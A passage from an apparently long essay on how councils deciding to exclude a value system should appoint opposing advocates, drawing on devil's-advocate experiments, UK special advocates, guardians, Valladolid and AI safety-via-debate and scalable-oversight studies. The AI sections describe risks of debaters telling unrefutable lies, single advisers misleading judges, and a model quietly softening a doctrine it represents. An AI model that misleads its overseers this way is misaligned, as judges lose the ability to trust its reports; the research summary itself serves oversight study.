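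The comparison also suggests why resources matter. Suppose each piece of evidence gives a movement a danger score from 0 to 100, every score is equally likely, and the judge takes the midpoint between the council's highest score and the movement's lowest. If each side collects nine pieces, those two scores will average 90 and 10, so the judge arrives at 50 on average, which is correct. If the movement can afford only one piece while the council still collects nine, the movement's score averages 50 and the judge arrives at 70 on average. She could correct for this if she knew how much each side had searched. Both sides should therefore have to tell her, and a common fund should pay for the movement's search if the movement can't.

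### Hearings in the laboratory

In the early 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker began testing such claims in experiments. In a 1972 study with Allan Lind, students acted as judges in an assault case. Some had first read about similar cases that led them to expect guilt. That expectation influenced their judgement less when two opposing lawyers presented the evidence than when one person presented the same facts for both sides.

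Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, studied how lawyers search for facts. Law students played the lawyers and gathered facts about a case, and the researchers controlled how many of those facts favoured each side. The students who represented a client searched harder when the early facts went against them, so a judge could hear a more even case than the facts justified.

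This bias towards the losing side has some value in decisions about exclusion, because a wrongful permanent exclusion may be the far worse mistake. But it would also make a cruel movement look better than it is. The experiments also compared adversarial presentation with a weak alternative, a neutral student who read out both sides of a case. Investigating judges in continental Europe do more than this, since they question witnesses and order further inquiries.

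### Assigned and sincere opponents

Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis pooled experiments on devil's advocates, people assigned to criticise a proposal. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), it found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who didn't. De Dreu and Weingart also report that disagreement before a discussion tends to improve group decisions, but the benefit quickly disappears as conflict grows more intense.

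Later work mostly supports this. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, counts 52 studies of structured conflict since 1969 and concludes that the experiments favour devil's advocacy, although most of the experimental groups were made up of students. In the experiment described in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, each team member held different pieces of the relevant information. Teams with a devil's advocate made better choices than teams that discussed freely, but had more ill feeling among their members.

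Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, asked whether an assigned critic works as well as a sincere one. In one experiment, which she describes in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), groups of four sat behind partitions and discussed by computer how much to pay an injured person. They had eight options, in steps of $75,000, and every participant favoured less than $150,000. The messages they received were scripted. In some groups, one supposed member argued for a high award. Some participants believed this was his real opinion, and others believed the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate, but his arguments were the same. People who thought he was sincere considered both sides more evenly, while those who thought he was playing devil's advocate came up with more arguments for their original view.

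Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested three kinds of devil's advocate on a management problem. Participants either didn't know the advocate's real view, knew that she held the opposite view, or knew that she believed what she argued. They proposed more and better solutions with a sincere dissenter than with any of the three advocates. The third result is the most surprising, because that advocate differed from the sincere dissenter only in having been asked to argue.

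This doesn't contradict Schwenk, who compared having a devil's advocate with having no critic. Nemeth and her colleagues measured thoughts and solutions, so their results don't show whether a panel would have judged a disputed charge correctly. In the economic models, a paid opponent mainly contributes evidence that nobody else would have looked for. Nemeth's experiments excluded that contribution because the arguments were identical.

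Opponents assigned to argue a side tend to come to believe it. Spamann (2019), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, randomly assigned law students to one side of a legal argument. Within 40 minutes, their predictions of the outcome were substantially biased towards that side. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), an article in the *Annual Review of Law and Social Science*, suggests that playing such a role also distorts how lawyers interpret evidence. A judge therefore learns little from an opponent's confidence, or from that of the officials who drafted the case for exclusion, and those officials shouldn't sit on the panel.

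Sincere disagreement may be more useful among the judges. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Real disagreement within a group did more than a devil's advocate to stop members from looking mainly for information that supported their preference. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) reports a later experiment, in which people were less inclined to keep putting money into a losing course of action when their group had mixed opinions and also used a devil's advocate. This gives some support for using both a paid opponent to find evidence and judges who already disagree to hear it.

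### The Promoter of the Faith

The original devil's advocate was an official of the Catholic Church called the Promoter of the Faith. The Church created the post in 1587 so that someone would argue against candidates for sainthood, for instance by claiming that their miracles were fraudulent. He put his objections in writing and the candidate's lawyer replied. Important steps in the process had no legal force unless he took part.

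The devil's advocate in a canonization opposed an honour, so if he wrongly won, a good person went without a title. An opponent of exclusion tries to stop a group from losing everything. But both argue against a proposal with eager supporters, before a decision-maker who may share their enthusiasm.

In 1983 Pope John Paul II changed the procedure so that officials called relators supervise a historical study of each candidate, which is supposed to include the unfavourable evidence. The Promoter kept his title, but he now chairs a meeting of theologians instead of arguing against the candidate. John Paul II canonised 482 people, far more than all his twentieth-century predecessors combined.

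The 482 canonisations do not show that the old Promoter had been keeping hundreds of doubtful candidates out. Of those saints, 340 were martyrs from Korea, Vietnam and China, whom the Pope canonised in three groups. Nearly all of them had been beatified, the step before sainthood, while the Promoter still had his old role. The Pope also wanted more saints from outside Europe, and the Church now required fewer miracles and allowed a case to begin much sooner after a death.

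Even if the change in the Promoter's role had caused the whole increase, the numbers would not show whether he had been blocking undeserving candidates or delaying deserving ones. His written objections would be better evidence, since historians could check which cases failed because of them and whether the objections were sound. But those records would not include the weak cases that bishops never submitted because they expected him to find the flaws.

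The Church can still hear a sincere opponent. When it considered Mother Teresa for sainthood, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, to argue against her. According to Spirituality & Health, the Church decided his argument was irrelevant, though Nemeth suspects the argument led to closer scrutiny of the evidence.

### Publicity for a cruel doctrine

A hearing may spread the doctrine it examines and hurt the people the doctrine targets. In 1985 a Toronto court tried Ernst Zündel, who published Holocaust denial, for spreading false news. His lawyer cross-examined survivors about whether their memories were real. Zündel was convicted but boasted that the trial had brought him a million dollars' worth of publicity.

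Courts can prevent some of this harm. At Zündel's retrial in 1988, the judge treated the Holocaust as an established fact that the prosecution didn't have to prove. When David Irving sued the historian Deborah Lipstadt for calling him a Holocaust denier, her lawyers chose not to call survivors as witnesses, because Irving was representing himself and could have questioned them. They relied on historians and documents instead, and won in 2000.

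An exclusion hearing can be even less harmful, because the opponent doesn't have to defend the doctrine. He can call it vile and still argue that the council has misread it, or that a ban on harming others would be enough. Most of the hearing can be conducted in writing, and people who fear the movement can give evidence in private, as long as the opponent is allowed to test it.

Some publicity is unavoidable because the council has to publish its reasons. A tiny sect gains the most from a famous hearing, since hardly anyone has heard of the sect before. But if the sect has forty quiet members, the council probably has no good case for excluding it and would do better not to start proceedings.

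### Hearings that change nothing

The other objection is that a hearing can make people accept a decision the council has already made. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested this in 1990 with 179 undergraduates, who had to meet a work goal set by an experimenter. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, some could speak only afterwards, when they could no longer affect it, and a third group had no say. Students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still rated it fairer than those who had no say did.

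This is encouraging for anyone who wants people to feel respected, but it is also a reason to be cautious about using satisfaction to judge whether a hearing works. The students had only a work goal at stake. People with much more to lose might be more resentful of a hearing that can't change the outcome, though bystanders could still find it reassuring.

A late hearing can be useful if it leaves a record for a future reviewer. But to affect the decision, the opponent has to speak before the judges commit themselves, and even that may not be enough. Kadi sent in his comments before his relisting and was still relisted.

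To check whether hearings affect decisions, each judge can record how probable the charges seem before and after the opponent speaks. If the figures almost never change, the hearings probably have little effect. A long run of successful exclusions would also suggest this, since thirty in a row would succeed only about 4% of the time if each had an independent 10% chance of failing at its hearing.

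A council may have a long run of successes because it expects a capable opponent and drops its weak proposals early, as the bishops perhaps did with weak candidates for sainthood. It should record the proposals it drops and its reasons, so that a reviewer can tell a careful council from one whose hearings are only for show.

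## Speaking for those who cannot appear

The opponent of an exclusion has to know what the holders of the value system would say, and normally he can ask them. But a council may keep the holders out of the room, usually because it relies on secret evidence. Other holders can't speak at all, such as young children, animals, future people and minds not yet created. Still others could speak but stay away, often because defending a hated view in public would identify them as holding it. Courts and parliaments have developed a different kind of representative for each situation.

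### Special advocates

Karamjit Singh Chahal, a Sikh separatist, spent more than six years in British detention while the government tried to deport him to India as a danger to national security. The courts never saw the full evidence. An advisory panel that included two senior judges did see it, but Chahal had no right to a lawyer there and learned only the outline of the case against him. The panel's advice stayed secret, and the minister was free to ignore it. In *Chahal v United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that these procedures gave him no proper way to challenge his detention. Its judges pointed to Canada, where they understood that a security-cleared lawyer could question witnesses while the accused was out of the room.

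Britain responded in 1997 by creating the Special Immigration Appeals Commission, a tribunal that hears secret evidence with the help of special advocates. Since 2013 the higher courts have been able to do the same in any civil case. The procedure runs roughly like this:

1. The government applies to rely on secret evidence. The Attorney General, who is also its chief legal adviser, appoints a special advocate for the person it wants to keep out.
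2. The advocate talks freely with that person and his ordinary lawyers, but hasn't yet seen anything secret.
3. The government gives the advocate the secret evidence. From then on the advocate needs permission to communicate with the person about the case, although the person may still send messages.
4. At a closed hearing, the advocate argues that the government should disclose more of the evidence, and challenges whatever stays secret.
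5. The judge decides on all the evidence and publishes as much of the reasoning as security allows.

The advocate acts in the excluded person's interests, but takes no instructions from him and isn't responsible to him, as the English judge Chamberlain (2026) explains in *Al-Libi v Home Office & others*.

The restriction in step 3 prevents leaks, because even a question can reveal a secret. If the advocate asks a suspect about a meeting in Leeds on 4 May, the suspect may work out who informed on him. But he may also be the only person who knows that the meeting never happened. In 2022 the government sought an injunction against the BBC over a report on an alleged MI5 informant. An MI5 officer gave evidence that the agency had never told the BBC's reporter whether the man worked for it. When the special advocates asked about this, MI5 repeated the claim in more detail. The Attorney General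 now admits that the claim was false. The special advocates had only MI5's word for it, although the reporter knew what MI5 had told him.

The European Court of Human Rights' *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009) concerned foreigners whom Britain had detained without trial after the September 11 attacks. The judges held that a special advocate is of little use unless the detainee knows enough about the allegations to instruct the advocate effectively. If the government alleges that a man attended a particular training camp between two dates, he can offer an alibi without learning where the information came from. The government accused two of the men of raising money for terrorists. It disclosed evidence that large sums passed through one man's bank account and that the other raised money by fraud, but withheld the evidence linking the money to terrorism. The men couldn't answer the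 allegation that this link existed, and the Court found in their favour.

Later that year, in *AF (No 3)*, the House of Lords applied the same rule to control orders. A minister now had to disclose the gist of the case or do without the secret evidence, and in AF's case the government gave up the order. Solicitors Journal's *Ansari v Chief Constable of North Wales Police* describes the standard as disclosing enough of the gist for someone to disprove the allegations. But Simon's *Policing Disclosure* (2026) reports that the High Court refused to apply it to a man whose phone an officer had seized under a terrorism law, and also rejected any halfway standard.

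An exclusion takes far more from people than a phone search does, so a council that relies on secret evidence should always have to disclose the gist of that evidence. It should restrict the advocate's conversations only as much as is needed to protect the secret. If it keeps the holders out for another reason, such as a fear that they will use the hearing to preach, their lawyer should be free to consult them throughout.

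### How well the system works

Special advocates do win cases. *Divisional Court publishes closed judgment in successful challenge against exclusion* (Simon, 2025) reports that they won a challenge for a judge and a journalist from Afghanistan who had been excluded from a British relocation scheme. When the advocates brought the claim, neither the judge nor the journalist knew that officials had decided against them.

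The latest full review, the Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022), covers the first five years of the 2013 law. Duncan Ouseley, the retired judge who wrote it, concluded that the procedure had met its main aim for both sides. Under the older rules, secret evidence was excluded from a case, so ministers couldn't use it to defend themselves and claimants couldn't benefit from it. Under the new procedure, for example, campaigners against arms sales to Saudi Arabia won an appeal that, in Ouseley's view, depended on evidence they never saw. But he was asked to review how the law had worked, not whether Parliament should have passed it.

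Ouseley also found that the advocates had good reason to complain about their support. Training had almost stopped during the period he reviewed. In 2012 a minister had described a database of secret judgments as nearly finished, but ten years later Ouseley was still recommending that the government build one. The advocates told him that government lawyers tended to withhold whole documents and leave the advocates to propose what could safely be disclosed, so they often had little to discuss with the excluded person while they could still talk freely. The government complained that advocates were using communication requests to get secret material disclosed, and Ouseley said he couldn't decide who was at fault.

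A judge can revoke permission to use the procedure. Ouseley found that no judge ever had, and the Ministry of Justice's *Report on the use of closed material procedure* (2026) records 16 new permissions and no revocations in the year to June 2025. That could mean that judges grant permission carefully or that they seldom reconsider it.

UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2021) records that 33 advocates had set out their criticisms together. In April 2024, when the UK government still hadn't responded to Ouseley's report, 25 of them, most of those in practice, told the Attorney General that they couldn't in good conscience accept new appointments. UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2024) adds that their pay rates hadn't changed since 2001. The government published its response in May 2024.

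The government rejected Ouseley's proposal to let advocates attend mediation, which it thought neither necessary nor appropriate, as the Law Gazette reports. Most damages claims settle, typically when the advocate and the government know how strong the secret evidence is but the claimant does not. The claimant therefore still has to judge an offer without the advocate's help at mediation. In *Washed-up* (2024), McCullough, one of the most experienced advocates, made his own return to the role depend on the government carrying out Ouseley's recommendations.

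An incident in January 2026 showed how exposed an advocate can be. Rachel Toney was representing Abu Faraj al-Libi, a Guantánamo prisoner who accuses British intelligence of complicity in his torture. She had kept secret files from a similar earlier case and used them to win a ruling on how widely the government must search for documents. Intelligence lawyers then pressed urgently for the files and discussed reporting her to her vetting officer or professional regulator. At 14:08 on 20 January, a government security officer emailed her that staff would collect the files that day. She replied at 14:31 that she was away and didn't agree to the removal of her notes. Shortly after 15:00, staff, including a member of the legal team acting against al-Libi, went through her safe, took the files and deleted a folder from her computer.

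In February, Chamberlain had ordered the files returned with the parties' consent. In June he held that an advocate does need permission to reuse secret documents in another case, though he would have given it to Toney. He declined to find that the intelligence officers had acted for an improper purpose, and found that no lawyer acting for the government side had read the files after staff took them. He also found that there had never been any basis for suggesting that she had behaved improperly, and he called the presence of someone from the opposing team "glaringly inappropriate". A council that appoints an advocate would need to ensure that whoever proposed the exclusion does not hold her files, set her pay or control her disciplinary record.

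### Guardians and future generations

In 1971 an English court returned six-year-old Maria Colwell from foster care to her mother. The local council didn't oppose the mother's application, so nobody in court argued that Maria should stay in foster care, although she was plainly distressed at leaving. Her stepfather killed her in January 1973. After a public inquiry, Parliament provided for courts to appoint a separate representative for the child in such cases, and one of the first uses was in unopposed applications.

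In England today, the representative, a children's guardian, investigates, appoints a solicitor for the child and tells the court what would be best. If a child who is old enough to instruct a lawyer disagrees, the solicitor follows the child, and the guardian gives a separate opinion. Representing a value system requires the same separation between what people want and what is good for them. A guardian who asked only what was best for a strict sect's members might sincerely conclude that they would be happier without their religion, and would then be arguing the council's case.

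Animals can show fear or pleasure, but they can't correct a lawyer who speaks for them. In 2007 an American court appointed the law professor Rebecca Huss to look after the interests of dogs seized from the football player Michael Vick's dogfighting operation. She arranged for nearly all of them to go to rescue groups, at a time when authorities usually put such dogs down. She could rely on behavioural tests of each dog, but no such tests are possible for people who don't exist yet.

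Several countries have nevertheless created offices to speak for future generations. In 2001, Israel's parliament established a commissioner who could demand information from ministries and comment on bills. Waiting for his opinion could delay a bill, so politicians had a reason to negotiate with him. They also came to resent the interference and the cost, didn't replace him when his term ended in 2006, and later abolished the post. In 2008, Hungary elected a commissioner who investigated environmental complaints and could intervene in court cases. Under the new constitution of 2012, the post became a deputy's job in a general human rights office, with weaker powers.

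Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016. Public bodies must take reasonable steps to follow the commissioner's recommendations or explain why they haven't, but the commissioner can't veto anything. The first commissioner opposed a motorway around Newport, which the Welsh government cancelled in 2019 against the advice of a planning inspector. The First Minister gave cost and environmental damage as his reasons, so it is hard to say how much difference her opposition made.

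Any parliament can easily close such an office, because the people it represents can't vote or protest. A settlement could protect the office by funding it in advance and requiring every party's consent to abolish it. Knowing what the office should say is harder. These commissioners mostly defended things that almost any future person would need, such as clean water and a stable climate. Whether to exclude a value system depends on what future people would value, and Yudkowsky's Americans of 1800 would have represented those of 2000 poorly. For minds that nobody has created, the council may even be deciding whether they will exist, since excluding the "worthy successor" view would mean that no successor ever exists to object.

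### Defending a position nobody defends

When both spouses want the Catholic Church to annul their marriage, neither has any reason to argue that it is valid. In 1741 Pope Benedict XIV therefore required an official, the defender of the bond, to make that argument in every case and to appeal if he lost the first time.

The US Supreme Court does something similar when a party stops defending a judgment it has won. In 1982 the Reagan administration abandoned a policy of denying tax exemptions to schools that discriminated by race. This meant it agreed on the central question with its opponent, Bob Jones University, which banned interracial dating. The Court asked William Coleman, a civil rights lawyer and former cabinet member, to defend the policy, and he won by eight votes to one. In 2000 neither side would defend a law that let courts admit some confessions even if police hadn't warned the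 suspect of his rights. The Court appointed Paul Cassell, a professor who had campaigned for the law for years, and he lost by seven votes to two. Appointing an advocate who already believes in the position may avoid some of the weakness Nemeth found in devil's advocates.

Coleman and Cassell could learn what they had to defend from a published judgment and a statute. A frightened religious minority may have left little in writing, and its members will want to help their defender without giving their names. American law has a precedent for representing people without naming them. In the 1950s Alabama demanded the membership list of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation whose members had lost jobs and received threats when people learned of their membership. In 1958 the Supreme Court let the organisation assert its members' rights for them, because members would have lost their anonymity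 by going to court to protect it.

A council should never treat silence as agreement. If nobody appears for a value system, the council should appoint a defender, let them accept anonymous evidence, and pay them whether they win or lose. It is harder to decide who may petition for a group that a government has already banned, since supporting the group may be a crime.

### Valladolid, 1550–1551

The most famous case of speaking for absent people began in April 1550, when Charles V, King of Spain and Holy Roman Emperor, halted new conquests in the Americas until a panel of theologians, lawyers and royal councillors had considered whether they were just. The panel, about fourteen men, met in Valladolid that summer, and nobody invited any Indians to take part. It had to decide whether the king could lawfully make war on the Indians before preaching to them, so that they would be easier to convert.

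Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, a scholar of Aristotle who had never crossed the Atlantic, spoke first, for about three hours. He gave four reasons for war against the Indians. He said that they had committed grave sins, above all idolatry and human sacrifice, and that they were barbarians by nature, whom wiser people ought to rule. He also argued that conquest would make it easier to spread the faith and would save innocent people from being sacrificed.

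Bartolomé de las Casas, a Dominican friar and former bishop of Chiapas, had once held Indians as forced labourers. He read aloud from a long Latin treatise for five days. He argued that the Indians had cities, laws and rulers, so they weren't barbarians in the sense that could justify ruling them by force. He also argued that neither the Pope nor the king had authority to punish unbelievers for sins in their own countries. He accepted a duty to protect the innocent from human sacrifice, but said that a war would kill far more of them than it saved.

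He then tried to explain human sacrifice as the people who practised it might have seen it. He argued that reason teaches everyone to offer God the best they have, and that nothing is more precious than human life. People who had never heard a convincing argument against sacrifice could therefore make the mistake of practising it in good faith. He didn't share their belief, and he wanted them to become Christians.

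The two men addressed the panel separately. One of the judges, the theologian Domingo de Soto, summarised their arguments, Sepúlveda wrote twelve objections, and Las Casas answered each of them. The panel met again in the spring of 1551 and then dispersed, and no one has found a verdict. The Crown spent years asking the judges for written opinions, of which hardly any survive. Both men claimed to have won. Sepúlveda's book defending the conquest was not printed in his lifetime, but the Crown soon licensed new expeditions. Its ordinances of 1573 replaced the word "conquest" with "pacification" and required settlers to try peaceful means first. Historians disagree about how much of this was due to Las Casas.

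The panel at Valladolid was advising one ruler about a war, whereas an exclusion hearing divides a settlement among rivals. That ruler also drew a large income from the Americas. But Las Casas had the same task as anyone who represents an absent value system, and his performance was obviously flawed. Sepúlveda put the number of sacrifices in Mexico at 20,000 a year, and Las Casas replied that there weren't even fifty. His figure was almost certainly far too low. Archaeologists have since found hundreds of skulls on the site of the main temple in Mexico City. An Aztec priest might have proudly given a higher number.

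### Who authorises the representative

Las Casas's authority came from the Spanish. The government had named him Protector of the Indians in 1516, and he had since continued in the role on his own initiative. Some Indian approval came later, in 1556, when a group of nobles in Mexico wrote to Charles's successor, Philip II, asking him to make Las Casas their protector. But they were Christians from a few leading families, and they could hardly speak for people elsewhere who still kept the old religion.

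British special advocates had a similar problem at first. Some detainees refused to deal with an advocate whom the government's legal adviser had appointed. Since 2005 the excluded person has almost always chosen an advocate from a list of security-cleared lawyers. The government keeps some influence, because it decides who gets clearance and can object that an advocate knows too much from an earlier case. Ouseley thought such objections reasonable if officials made them quickly and gave reasons.

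People who hold the view and can be reached should choose their own representative, even if the council's rules keep them out of the hearing. If they are divided, each faction needs its own, since leaders may prefer an advocate who never mentions the moderates. When none of them can choose, someone with no stake in the outcome should choose for them, which rules out the council and its allies. Even with these safeguards, the representative, whether a barrister, a friar or an AI system, may misstate the view.

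A representative can misstate the value system he speaks for. If he makes it sound gentler than it is, as Las Casas did, the council has every reason to expose him. If he makes it sound crueller or concedes a point the holders would contest, the council benefits and will keep quiet. The rules should therefore guard most closely against concessions. They could let him attack any part of the council's case but require the holders' consent before he admits a fact or accepts a settlement. If he can't ask the holders, he should leave the point for the council to prove.

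Living people who hold the value system can also check the representative's account of their beliefs. They could read a draft anonymously and mark what they reject. A stricter version resembles the economist Bryan Caplan's ideological Turing test. A coin toss decides whether a believer or the representative writes each of twenty short passages, and the readers guess who wrote each one. A reader who couldn't tell them apart would get fifteen or more right only about 2% of the time. If many readers do that well, the representative has missed something, and their comments may show what. The test doesn't measure effort, so a representative could pass it and still argue badly.

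No such check exists for people of the future. The nearest substitute is to have several representatives from different traditions each write an account of the view without seeing the others' drafts. Disagreement between the accounts is more useful than agreement, which wouldn't prove much because the representatives may share the prejudices of their time. If one representative writes that the successors would replace living people by force and two write that they would ask first, the council can hardly claim to be 95% sure what the successors would do.

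## AI systems as advocates for challenged value systems

Sometimes nobody will agree to defend a value system. A lawyer who argues for a movement that teaches cruelty, for example, may lose clients and friends. When no person volunteers, a council could appoint a large language model, which doesn't face those losses and can argue for a wide range of positions on request.

If an AI advocate represented the sect that plans to engineer its descendants so that they can't help being devout, it would have to make the strongest case for the plan that members would recognise as their own. Members might believe that losing one's faith is the worst thing that can happen to anyone, and that parents who could prevent it but didn't would be like parents who refused their child a vaccine. The advocate would also have to cross-examine the council's published grounds, for instance by asking which branch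 of the sect wrote the passage the council quotes. It would have to answer the judge's questions too, including some that the sect's writings don't cover.

Human special advocates can't freely question the excluded person once they have seen the secret evidence. A model could also ease this problem. The council could run two copies of the model and show the evidence to only one. The other copy would keep questioning the value system's holders and pass everything it learned to the first, and it couldn't leak the evidence because it had never seen it. If the evidence concerned a particular meeting, this copy wouldn't know which one, but it could easily ask about every meeting in a year.

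### The debate game

Researchers have studied AI advocates mainly for another purpose, helping people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a zero-sum game between two systems in front of a human judge. Both systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which one gave the most true, useful information.

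"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to think of the passport herself. She also doesn't have to hear everything about Alaska and Bali, because each reply addresses the point on which the other side's case most depends.

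A mathematical example shows how a weak judge might supervise a much stronger debater. Suppose Alice states how many of the first trillion numbers are prime, which is too many for the judge to check. Alice must also give a count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong too, so Bob picks that half and Alice has to divide it again. After about forty halvings they disagree about a single number, and the judge can check whether it is prime. More generally, perfect debaters could help a judge who can only make quick checks to settle any problem in the class PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

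The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show where this is true. They worry that judges may just keep their earlier beliefs, and that a much stronger debater could tell lies that the weaker one can't refute.

Two features of the game don't carry over to an exclusion hearing. First, Irving's debaters choose what to argue and may agree, so nobody has to lie, whereas the council would assign its advocate a side. This matters less if the advocate only has to argue that the council hasn't proved its case, since it can do that honestly. The second difference is harder to remove. The argument about primes ends with something the judge can check, but she couldn't check the answer if the argument about the sect came down to whether it is worse to live without faith or without the ability to doubt.

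### Experiments with a known answer

Most experiments on debate have used questions with a known answer, so that researchers can measure how often the judge is right. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, asked judges questions about science fiction stories they hadn't read. In each debate, two people who had read the story argued, one for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. Many of the debaters came from a university debating team. They could show the judge short quotations, which the software certified as genuine. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the right answer half the time.

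Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used similar stories but had language models do the arguing. The judges' accuracy in the two studies was:

| Study | Debaters | Judges | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | Models | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
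| Khan and colleagues | Models | Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

When Michael and colleagues replaced their human debaters with GPT-4, debate did no better than a single adviser. Khan's team got better results from models, partly by generating up to sixteen versions of each argument and keeping the most persuasive one. Judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was. This is good evidence for giving the council's lawyers an opponent, at least when the judge can verify quotations.

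*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) extended the tests to nine tasks, including mathematics and logic, with models as judges. Debate beat a single adviser on all of them. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, it often did as well by answering the question itself. Some of the earlier success therefore came from debaters showing the judge passages it hadn't seen. An AI advocate should similarly be useful when the council has quoted three chapters of a rulebook and left out the fourth, but may add less when everyone has read the whole book and disagrees about what it means.

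Kenton's team also let the single adviser choose which answer to defend. The judges then believed it as often when it was wrong as when it was right. A council that asked one model for a neutral report on a movement would run the same risk.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later studies chose judges with mistaken beliefs, who more closely resemble a hostile council. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people on disputed claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9%, while consulting a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%.

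Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked questions about ten little-known technologies and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser again didn't help. Each question had two possible answers, so the judges still did only a little better than chance. A weighted vote among several people reached 65.3%.

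Language models gained less from debate as judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, although that drop may have been chance. When similar judges discussed a case, those in a correct minority switched to the majority's answer more often than those in an incorrect minority did. The pattern was reversed in diverse panels, which is another reason to choose judges from traditions that disagree.

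*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for some of the mixed results. One model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, another criticised it, and a weaker model judged. Criticism helped in three of five combinations of models. In all three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the judge treated the criticism as one more opinion to summarise. A single criticism brought nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

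The pattern rests on only five combinations, and Elasky and colleagues don't claim that it holds where nobody can verify the answers. Still, it suggests that a council should spend less time on long exchanges and more on checking what the advocate says. For example, if the advocate claims that a later ruling by the sect's elders forbade the engineering plan, somebody has to find that ruling.

### Questions without a known answer

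*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest experiment to a dispute about values. The experiment used 145 moral dilemmas and contested opinions, such as whether it is more important to do one's duty or to see a wrongdoer punished. The researchers could not score the judge's accuracy, so they measured which side won.

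The judge, a language model, tended to pick the same side of a question whichever models were debating. In debates where both sides spoke at once, its verdicts on a given question agreed about 85% of the time. Carro and colleagues suspect that the judge's existing opinions explain much of this agreement. One side of each question could also have had better arguments, and it is hard to tell which explanation is right when the questions have no known answer.

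When the debaters took turns, the judge favoured whoever spoke second. A council could avoid this bias by having both sides submit their statements at the same time.

An AI advocate is therefore easier to justify for the factual part of an exclusion than for the moral verdict. Debate has sometimes made judges more accurate on questions like whether the sect has a working plan to alter embryos. When judges decide whether such a plan is intolerable, the advocate can make sure they hear a case they might not have thought of, but no experiment shows that hearing it brings them closer to the truth.

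### AI devil's advocates in groups

Other researchers have put language models into group discussions to challenge the majority. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, a 2025 study of an AI devil's advocate, a junior member of one group said afterwards that the model had made them feel less alone: "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". But the effect on the groups' decisions was subtle, and another junior member thought the AI wasn't worth the effort if the outcome would be the same.

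A model that objects on instruction may also have the weakness of human devil's advocates, who provoke less fresh thinking than sincere dissenters do. It could still help a doubtful judge on a council to speak up, because hers would not be the only objection.

The instructions given to an AI advocate matter a great deal. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) prints the instructions for a model that took part in group discussions about choosing a job applicant. The model had to identify the group's favourite and then argue for a rival, "gently but clearly", in no more than 75 words. It had to keep to factual differences, invent nothing, and avoid judging which qualities were important.

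Every AI advocate should be barred from making things up, but one that speaks for a value system should be allowed to say what is important, because that is often what the dispute is about. If it could only list facts about a religious sect, it couldn't explain why the members think faith matters more than the freedom to lose it.

### Stating a view the model rejects

Developers train many models to avoid endorsing cruel or hateful views, and those are the views most likely to need an appointed advocate. A model may refuse to write the case, but the council would notice and could look for another advocate.

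A softened version is harder to detect. A model asked to speak for the sect might write that its members "hope to raise their children in a supportive religious community". The judges might admit the sect because of this statement and later discover what the sect really plans. Or they might discover the plan during the hearing and conclude that the sect had tried to hide it, although the sect didn't write the statement.

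Carro and colleagues guarded against a similar problem in their 2026 experiments. Both debaters were copies of a model trained to be truthful, and the researchers worried that the copies would drift towards the same position and express it in different words, so they told each debater to stick to one coherent general view. A council could give its advocate the same instruction, but that wouldn't show whether the advocate's view matched that of the people who hold the value system.

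The 2025 experiment by Carro and colleagues gives some idea of how well models argue against their own opinions. They put each question to four models five times, reworded it, and kept only the questions on which every model's answer stayed the same. The models won more debates when they argued for the answer they had given. But when another model compared individual arguments side by side, it rated those against the debater's own answer as clearer and more relevant. An AI advocate that disagrees with the value system it defends might therefore write a clear, relevant case and still lose the hearing.

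The debaters may have won more often with their own answers because the judge also preferred those answers, rather than because they argued better. The experiment also doesn't show how a model would argue for a doctrine that its developer had trained it to refuse, since disagreeing about a moral dilemma is much milder than rejecting a movement that celebrates torment.

### Asking the holders to spot the model

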